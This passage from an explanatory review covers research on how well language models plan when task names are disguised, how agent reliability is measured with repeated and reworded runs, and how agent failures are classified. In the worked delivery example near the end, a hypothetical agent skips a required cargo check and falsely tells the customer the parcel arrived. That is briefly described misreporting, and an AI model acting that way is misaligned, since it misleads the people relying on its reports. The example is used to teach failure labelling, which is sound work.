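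They therefore recommended pairing a language model with a sound verifier that rejects bad plans and prompts the model for another. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends the same for o1, which it treats as a better but still fallible generator of candidate plans. The recommendation would be sensible even if the retrieval theory were false, because a model that really plans can still make mistakes.

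The 5% ceiling depended partly on the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got 22.3% on Mystery Blocksworld from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predates o1's generation, by putting solved examples in the prompt. They then had the model check its own plan action by action, taking a majority vote over five checks, and try again if it found a mistake. This raised the score on Mystery Blocksworld to 37.8%, and on ordinary Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%.

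Replacing the self-checks with a perfect checker gave 37.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, no better than the model's own checks. So the model's main difficulty with the disguised problems was finding a correct plan in ten retries, which was harder for it than recognising one.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published results on newer models in 2025 and extended them in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, so that no model could have seen the answers. The domains include the sliding-box puzzle Sokoban, running a lift (Miconic) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack). Some tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

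Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the PDDL files, one solved example from each of two other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run a planner. For comparison, three classical planners got 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 of the 360 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

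The disguised versions replaced the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings:

| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
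| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 solved some tasks with familiar names and none with disguised names, the same pattern as in 2024. GPT-5 solved 152 disguised tasks, many of them far larger than any in the original test. Corrêa and colleagues think OpenAI's training for problems that require reasoning probably explains the jump. This fits o1's earlier lead, though the two GPT models presumably differ in other ways.

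These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans in domains like these. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks under names that carried no information about the task. The results don't answer the objection about guarantees, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks under their original names, and Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to tell valid plans from invalid ones. The objection about computing resources also still holds, since the classical planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

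I would be more careful with the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner.

Its lead of 11 tasks over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 Childsnack tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31 in Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples and send back data. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201.

### What the renamed scores can show

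Replacing names with random strings leaves a problem's structure intact, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could often recognise that structure. In its reasoning traces, Gemini consistently identified the disguised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. When it recognised Blocksworld, it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and rebuilding from there. Renaming therefore can't rule out that a model is recalling a strategy for a familiar kind of problem.

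The model lost seven tasks in each group, though, going from 141 to 134 in the four domains it failed to recognise and from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised. If it had relied mainly on recall, it should have lost much more in the first group. This is decent evidence against recall as the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a model might draw on a familiar strategy without naming the domain in its trace.

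Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens (the units of text in which it works through a problem) on the disguised tasks, an increase that the success rate does not measure. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its failures. A lower limit would probably have widened the gap in success rate between the original and disguised tasks.

Some scores rose after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30 to 34 in Transport, Gemini 3 Pro from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 to 41 in Spanner. Familiar names may occasionally mislead a model, but chance is a likelier explanation for much of the increase, because each model had only one attempt at each task. A drop of four could also be due to chance.

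This hardly matters for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which both solved fewer tasks in all eight domains after the renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer in seven, but in four of those the difference was a single task. Its total loss of 14 tasks has a standard error of about 9, estimated from the spread across domains. Familiar names probably do help it a little, but 5.7% is a rough figure, and a more precise one would require repeated runs.

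### Renaming a few names at a time

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. None of the problems needed more than ten steps. Qwen 2.5-72B produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them.

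They wanted to separate the difficulty a language model has with a problem's structure from the difficulty it has with the vocabulary. They measure structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan. A standard planning heuristic, *h*_add, estimates this length well without solving the problem, by treating actions as if they never undid anything. In the delivery, a truck that drove to Calais would also still be in Paris. The heuristic's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths across three domains. But renaming changes neither the shortest plan nor the estimate, so no measure of this kind could have predicted that Qwen's score would fall.

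With 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 52% to 80% with the original names and 26% to 55% with none of them. Debnath and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between these two levels, not on the individual steps between them. Since the same problems appear at every level, counting how many switched from solved to unsolved would be more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals.

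They attribute the whole fall to how well the model could interpret the names. That may be right, but copying errors could also have contributed. Qwen never refused to answer, and the additional failures were malformed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Miscopying a strange token can produce a malformed action, and a plan with a miscopied name fails even if the reasoning behind it was sound. The prompt also asked Qwen to return only the action sequence, which left it little room to write out its reasoning.

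Their paper opens with the claim, citing PlanBench, that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks. Results from Corrêa and colleagues had already made that claim out of date. Qwen's drop is good evidence that names affect its performance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop was much smaller, so one can't assume the same of language models in general.

### The same blocks as a graph

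*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) changed the form of the problem as well as the names, by turning Blocksworld into a puzzle about rewriting a graph. The table becomes a root node, each block a node attached to the one below it, and the hand a "transfer node" that can hold one other node. Unstacking a block becomes detaching a leaf. The puzzle no longer describes physical towers, although "leaf" and "detach" still have ordinary meanings.

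They asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan as well as a valid one. They arranged the blocks so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

*C* = Σ 2 × depth(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of blocks in the new tower, the sum runs over those blocks, and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*. Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does placing each target block except the lowest. In one of their problems, block b3 had seven blocks on top of it and had to go onto b16, which had three, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

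Gemini could solve the problems when they were described as graphs instead of block towers, but less reliably. As the number of target blocks grew, it failed earlier on the graph version, occasionally from about 90 targets and consistently beyond 150. When the towers also grew in number and height, it solved some larger problems in graph form than in block form, but made more mistakes on the smaller ones.

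Bohnet and colleagues' claim that Gemini tracks the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision" is harder to accept. They report valid plans for about 58% of the problems with many targets but optimal plans for only 21%, which would make roughly a third of the valid plans optimal. When they put two target blocks in each tower, so that the targets could get in each other's way, the optimal share fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

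Gemini's advantage over the classical planners is also partly due to the test conditions. The planners had 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The problems also don't need much search, because their shortest plans follow from a simple formula. A solver can clear each target in turn and then build the tower.

Their most useful evidence for the dispute is the length of Gemini's reasoning. On problems it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. We would expect this from a model that works through the blocks one at a time, and the visible summaries of Gemini's reasoning list them that way. The pattern fits recall of a finished plan less well, though any method that writes out each step once would produce a similar one.

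### Renaming an agent's tools

The names an agent sees are mainly those in its list of tools. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions available to agents in 16 environments, including a simulated web shop, a database and a household. They used synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other. Both versions kept a full description of what each action does, so an agent could get all the information it needed by reading the descriptions.

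A common way to train an agent is to record a stronger model's runs and train a weaker model to imitate them. The weaker model may learn what the actions are for, or it may learn to produce the particular words in the recordings. A test that uses the same words can't distinguish the two.

In the web shop, AgentLM-14b, which had this training, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5 scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 under the same conditions. Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Gu and colleagues also tested several models before and after training them. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, training raised Gemma3-4b's score by 34 points with the original names, but by only about 10 with the new ones. In the web shop, however, Qwen3-8b kept nearly all of its gain under the new names.

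Scores for models without this training mostly changed little. One exception was GPT-5-mini, whose score in one version of the web shop fell from 36.2 to 34.2 with synonyms and to 1.25 with symbols.

In some of the trajectories, the trained agents failed because they didn't use the information they needed to recover, even though they had it. When the web shop's "click" became "press", one agent kept trying to click, although the environment had told it that only "find" and "press" were valid. In the household environment, another kept issuing "go to" after repeated error messages.

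Gu and colleagues measured the habit by offering both names at once. If an agent uses the old name *o* times and the new name *s* times in a task, its ratio for that task is (*o* + 1)/(*s* + 1). Interface Reliance is the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks, so 1 means no overall preference. Suppose a delivery agent can call the same tool by its old name, "drive", or its new name, "navigate", and over three tasks it uses them 9 and 0 times, 4 and 4 times, and 0 and 1 times. The ratios are 10, 1 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is about 1.7. Gu and colleagues ran every test with the names listed in both orders and averaged the counts to cancel any effect of which name came first.

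In the household environment, AgentLM-70b scored 9.9 on Interface Reliance, while the untrained models stayed close to 1. But in the web shop it scored 0.93, even though its success there had fallen from 50.2 to 2.3 when only the synonyms were available. An agent can evidently depend on the old names being available without showing a preference for them, so Interface Reliance can miss failures that the renaming test exposes.

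An agent's dependence on the original names can also change during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8b for eight passes through the recorded runs and tested it after each one. In the database environment, early training raised the score under the original names but lowered it under the new ones, and further training recovered much of the loss. The recovery was weaker in an environment where the agent operates a computer through typed commands. A developer who tracked only the score under the original names could stop training when the agent had become more dependent on them.

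## Repeating and rewording the task, 2024 to 2026

Most of the renaming tests gave a model one attempt at each problem, but an agent that serves customers will get the same request many times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer-service agent can't discard a run in which it paid the wrong refund.

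In τ-bench, one language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning an item or changing a flight. The agent has tools and a written policy it must follow. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The retail part has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, according to *CAST* (2026). *CAST*, a study of how to train tool-calling agents, still used pass^k in August 2026.

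GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been even lower, at about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

### What the average leaves open

For a single task with success probability *p*, pass^k is *p*^*k*. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average of *p*^*k* over its tasks, so it depends on how the successes are spread. Here are three delivery agents that all succeed in 90% of runs:

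| How the successes are spread | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first two agents are one point apart at pass^2 and 15 points apart at pass^8, so a tester who runs each task only twice can hardly tell them apart.

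Pass^k measures success over repeated attempts at the same task. If eight customers each bring a task drawn at random, each of the three agents has a 43% chance of completing all eight. The third agent's only advantage is that its failures are predictable.

To estimate pass^k from *n* runs of a task with *c* successes, the tester takes every possible set of *k* runs and counts the share in which all succeeded:

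pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only successes, which gives a pass^3 of 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

A language model plays the customer in τ-bench and may phrase things differently from run to run, so a low pass^k can reflect the wording as well as the agent's own randomness. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes τ²-bench, a later version in which the customer can also use tools and change the data that both sides work on. Another extension, τ-trait, gives customers different personas in 218 tasks across retail, airlines, telecoms and telehealth. These conversations are more realistic, but they change many things at once, and measuring the effect of wording requires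 changing only the wording.

### Rewording a flight booking

Gupta's benchmark, ReliabilityBench, includes a request to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger named Bob. The database contains two flights, priced at 500 and 300. The run succeeds if it ends with a confirmed reservation for Bob on the cheaper one.

A tester can replace "book" with "reserve", give the date in another format, mention Bob first, add an irrelevant detail, or have the customer give a wrong date and then correct it. None of these changes affects which flight is right, so the original check on the final state still works. Some of the changes Gupta lists need more care. For example, replacing a date with "tomorrow" preserves the meaning only if the agent can find out today's date.

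Gupta assigns a weight to each kind of change and adds up the weights of the changes applied to get a rewording level, ε. At ε = 0.1, the changes are synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions. At ε = 0.2, they also include irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and free paraphrases. The weights are Gupta's choice, so a request at 0.2 isn't measurably twice as hard as one at 0.1.

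A third setting, λ, controls how often tools fail; at λ = 0.2, about one call in six goes wrong. Gupta combines all three in what he calls the reliability surface:

*R*(*k*, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, with requests reworded at level ε and tools failing at level λ

*R*(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate. Varying the settings together is useful because their effects may not simply add up. For example, an odd phrasing might lead the agent to make an extra tool call, which may then fail.

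With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and with GPT-4o from 95.0% to 88.8%. The steepest drop came at ε = 0.1, where the changes are mildest.

For Gemini, those percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs. A drop of 14 would be unlikely to happen by chance if the runs were independent, but they come from only 20 tasks. Each task was run eight times at every rewording level, twice with each of two agent designs, with and without tool faults. Two tasks that became nearly impossible after rewording could account for the whole drop. If one rewording accidentally changed what the customer was asking for, and all eight runs used it, that could lower the success rate by five percentage points.

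Twenty tasks are therefore too few to say how much rewording hurts performance in general. Two trials per setting are also too few to say much about repetition, as the first two rows of the table above show. Gupta acknowledges that more trials would reveal a steeper decline. His advice to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark goes well beyond these measurements, which include no production data. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were also old models by 2026.

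Gupta also concludes that simpler agents hold up better. He compares ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. At ε = 0.2, Gemini succeeded in 72 of 80 runs with ReAct and 69 of 80 with Reflexion, a difference that could easily be chance.

The surface is less well measured than the plain success rates. Gupta's plot gives a pass^2 of 96.88% without rewording or faults, but that point has only 40 pairs of runs, which cannot produce 96.88%. That percentage matches the success rate pooled over both fault levels. He also defines a "surface volume" by integrating over ε and λ from 0 to 1, although he measured neither beyond 0.2.

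### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested more models on more tasks. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when a task is repeated? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
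| Robustness | Does it stay accurate when conditions change? | Tool faults, altered interfaces, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent that gives every delivery an 80 and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a dispatcher decide which parcels to check, because failed deliveries get the same rating as successful ones. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination. For safety, GPT-4o checks the record of each run for violations such as an excessive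 refund.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. They weight the other three dimensions equally. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that different uses call for different weights, and that two correlated measures would count the same strength twice. The reviewer also doubted that a model's own confidence ratings are a good basis for measuring predictability. Rabanser and colleagues had already written that people who use commercial models usually have no other confidence estimate.

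Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions for a general assistant. These may require web searches, calculations or information from attached files, and a program compares each answer with the correct one. τ-bench supplied 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and others had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. A wrong answer key can make an agent that handles the task correctly fail every time, which lowers its accuracy but makes it look consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve.

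Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. The researchers point out that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings people use. The reasoning models didn't offer a temperature setting and ran on their defaults, so their results are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

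### The consistency score and its correction

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task. Its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that delivers the parcel in four runs out of five has *p* = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36. Three out of five gives 0.04. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

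The formula comes from the variance of the outcomes, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The variance is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals ¼. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)².

The first version of the study used a different formula, and four readers independently noticed that it didn't work. The formula divided the sample variance, the usual estimate of variance from a small number of runs, by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracted the result from 1. With five runs, the sample variance is 5/4 times *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio is 1.25 for any *p* unless all five runs agree. The formula then gives −0.25, which the program raised to 0.

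| Successes in five runs | First formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first formula thus in effect counted the tasks on which all five runs agreed. This count is meaningful, but it does not distinguish an agent that fails once in five runs from one that fails twice.

On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the team traces the error to their use of the sample variance, but the divisor was also a problem. If they had replaced the sample variance with *p*(1 − *p*) and kept the old divisor, the ratio would have been exactly 1, and every task with mixed results would still have scored 0. The correction works because it also changes the divisor to the largest variance any task could have.

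The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but a few runs often split unevenly between success and failure, so its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two. The Princeton team chose to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate the agent's underlying behaviour. That choice is defensible, but it means these scores aren't comparable with scores from studies that used a different number of runs.

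The score also needs to be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time, so its pass^5 can't be higher than that. Yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15, presumably because it fails so many tasks every time.

Two other consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes in two runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares the order. Suppose a delivery agent looks up a parcel, loads it, drives twice and unloads it, but on the next run loads the parcel before looking it up. The mix of actions is identical, so the first measure gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires replacing two of the five actions, so the second gives 0.6.

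Scores on the tracker range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a weakness in planning. But by these definitions the order score can never exceed the mix score, because runs with the same actions in the same order must also have the same mix. Only the size of the gap could be evidence of a planning weakness, and some changes of order are harmless. Looking up a parcel after loading it usually makes no difference, but charging a customer's card before checking the stock matters if something interrupts the run.

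### Tool faults, altered interfaces and reworded requests

Each robustness score is the share of its ordinary accuracy that an agent keeps, capped at 1, so a drop from 75% to 63% on reworded requests gives 0.84. These are the scores for the 15 agents on the tracker:

| Change | Lowest | Average | Highest | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Altered interfaces | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 9 |
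| Reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 2 |

The cap makes the averages slightly too low. If a change has no effect on an agent, the measured ratio may still be 0.95 one time and 1.05 another, and the cap lowers the second to 1. An average of 0.97 is therefore roughly what one might see if tool faults had done almost no harm. The cap also lowers the average for rewording, but probably not by enough to explain a value of 0.86.

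The Princeton team call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is reworded, and say that sensitivity to phrasing varies substantially between models. In this table, the range from lowest to highest is about equally wide for all three changes. But most agents are close to the maximum score on tool faults, with a few well below it, while nearly all lose some performance on reworded requests.

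What these tests show about agents depends on how hard each test was, and the fault test was very mild. The program that injects faults picks one call in five, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a run of ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of receiving any fault. By contrast, Iannillo and colleagues had at least one fault in 395 of their 450 runs, and there the task-completion score fell by two thirds.

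The interface changes were mild too. In τ-bench, `reservation_id` became `reservationId`, 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the result arrived inside an extra layer of formatting. The agent could read the new parameter names in the tool descriptions. The harsher renaming by Gu and colleagues made some agents lose nearly all of their score.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. It was told to keep all the information, and a filter removed formatting debris and very short results. Rabanser and colleagues don't describe any check that the meaning stayed the same, and in their own samples it sometimes seems to have changed. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A reworded version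 names both France and Paris, so the agent doesn't have to work them out, and asks for "recent census data", which an older census might also fit. In a sample for the airline tasks, written in a style not used for the main results, a customer with three checked bags becomes a customer who will have three bags "with me".

If slips like these are common, some of the measured loss comes from agents that answered the new request correctly and got no credit. Someone would have to read a sample of the failed rewordings to find out how much. Part of the loss is probably still real, since users do make typing errors and leave things out.

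Rewording the task reduced most of the leading models' accuracy only a little in τ-bench, but several lost a lot in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, however the customer words it. They think a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake. Another likely reason is that τ-bench agents, unlike GAIA agents, can ask the customer what they meant.

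### Telling a rewording effect from chance

A metamorphic test of a reworded request checks that the verdict stays the same. This works for a program that always does the same thing. But if an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task under either wording, and the tester runs each version once, the two results will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who counted each difference as a violation would find the agent very sensitive to wording, although the wording had no effect. For agents that vary from run to run, the test has to compare success rates, which requires repeated runs of both versions.

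The main weakness of *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) is its lack of repeats. The study gave seven models 19 problems from subjects such as physics and economics, each in eight versions: the unchanged problem, a paraphrase, a different order of facts, a longer text, a shorter text, an academic setting, a business setting, and a version that adds a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception. The researchers acknowledge that this last version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. The models had no tools, so the study tests written reasoning and bears on planning agents only indirectly.

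Each model answered each version of a problem once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers would have varied somewhat even without rewording. De Zarzà and colleagues included the unchanged problem to measure that variation, but they ran it only once per problem, which isn't enough.

They scored an answer by turning it and a reference solution into vectors with a small language model and taking the cosine of the angle between them. This measures whether two texts are about similar things. A solution that follows the right steps and ends with the wrong number can score almost as high as a correct one, while a correct solution in an unusual style may score lower. They called a response stable if its score moved by less than 0.05:

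| Model | Average score | Average change | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to whole numbers out of 152, which is 19 problems times all eight versions, so the stability score seems to include the unchanged problem. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have cut off answers from models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

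The differences between the versions are probably more informative than the differences between the models. Putting a problem in an academic or business setting barely changed most models' scores. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.171 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.270. Adding a contrast was the only change that lowered every model's score, by 0.088 to 0.449, but it was also the one that didn't strictly preserve the meaning.

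De Zarzà and colleagues emphasise a different result, that larger models are less robust than smaller ones of the same family. Their figures support this for Qwen3. The Hermes results are mixed, since the larger model's score changed more on average but was stable more often. The larger gpt-oss model was more robust on both measures.

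## Sorting failures into categories, 2025 to 2026

Developers can't tell from a fall in the success rate what to repair. Since 2025, several research groups have read large numbers of failed trajectories and sorted them into categories, so that developers can see which problems to fix first.

### Building the categories

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built their categories from failed runs of three systems: a shop assistant in τ-bench; Flash, which diagnoses faults in cloud services by following a troubleshooting guide; and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs several agents that browse the web and work with files. Three annotators read the trajectories step by step. Wherever an agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, they noted the step, what went wrong and why.

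The annotators started without a list of categories. If a new note resembled an old one, they reused the old description. Otherwise, they wrote a new one. For a delivery agent, "left Paris although the reply said loading was queued" and "read a price in pounds as euros" might both end up under "misread a tool's reply", while "loaded the parcel without the signature the customer wanted" would need its own category. From time to time, the annotators merged related descriptions and tightened the definitions. They stopped when new trajectories no longer produced new kinds of failure, then froze the definitions and relabelled the earlier runs.

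The finished scheme also needs rules for borderline cases. Barke and colleagues wrote yes/no questions for each category. For example, a failure counts as an invalid tool call only if the tool reported a malformed request and the main cause wasn't a network problem.

They tested the categories, unchanged, on 45 failed runs from nine other task domains. The percentages they report account for 44 of the 45. This is good evidence that people can use the categories on new material, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because an annotator with a fixed list will usually find a category that roughly fits.

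The work is slow. Labelling 170 runs took 62.5 hours, at 20 to 24 minutes each. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 separate failures.

### Agreement beyond chance

Categories are of little use if two people who read the same run choose different ones. The share of runs on which they agree is a misleading measure, because two annotators who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

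κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 failed deliveries into "misread a reply" and "ignored an instruction", and each uses both labels equally often. By chance they would both choose the first label 25% of the time and both choose the second 25% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 80 deliveries, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

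The same 80% can be worthless if one label dominates:

| | Labels used equally | One label used 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more.

### Four schemes

Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 for systems in which several agents work together. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and failed verification. The modes include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, and acting in ways that contradict the agent's stated reasoning.

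TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues (2025), labels every error in both successful and failed runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, by Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), describes it as containing 841 errors from 148 runs, sorted into more than 20 categories. Each error is marked with its location in the trajectory and its impact (low, medium or high).

Barke and colleagues give each failed run one label, for its critical step. Their nine categories are failing to follow instructions or the plan, inventing information, making an invalid tool call, misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding what the user wanted, lacking information from the user, lacking a suitable tool, running into a safety or access block, and system failure.

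Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, or APB, label plans instead of finished runs. A plan can have several of their six errors at once:

| Code | Error | Example from the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Misunderstands the goal | Plans to fetch a parcel from London |
| E2 | Stops early or omits part of the task | Never unloads the parcel |
| E3 | Breaks an instruction or constraint | Sends the parcel by train, not by truck |
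| E4 | Has faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | Drives off before loading |
| E5 | Misunderstands what a tool does | Uses the lookup tool to load |
| E6 | Invents facts or results | Relies on a ferry booking that doesn't exist |

### One failed delivery, four diagnoses

Suppose the delivery from Paris to London goes wrong like this:

1. The agent looks up the parcel and finds it at dock 4 in Paris.
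2. It calls the loading tool without a dock number, and the tool rejects the call.
3. It repeats the call correctly. The tool replies that loading is queued, and the agent notes that the parcel is on board.
4. The company's procedure requires a cargo check before departure. The agent skips it and drives to Calais.
5. It drives on to London, where the unloading tool finds no cargo.
6. It tells the customer that the parcel has arrived.

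An annotator could reasonably label the run as follows:

| Scheme | What receives a label | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | The run | Disobeyed the task specification; failed verification |
| TRAIL | Every error | Formatting error at step 2, the misreading at step 3, non-compliance at step 4, hallucination at step 6 |
| AgentRx | The critical step | Misread a tool's output, at step 3 |
| APB | The decision to drive off at step 4 | E3 for the skipped check, E4 because the parcel wasn't loaded |

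A developer who used AgentRx would work on how the agent reads replies, and one who used MAST would work on how it follows procedures. Either fix would have prevented this failure. Because the schemes can classify the same failure differently, their counts can't be compared directly, even when the annotators make no mistakes.

### What APB found about plans

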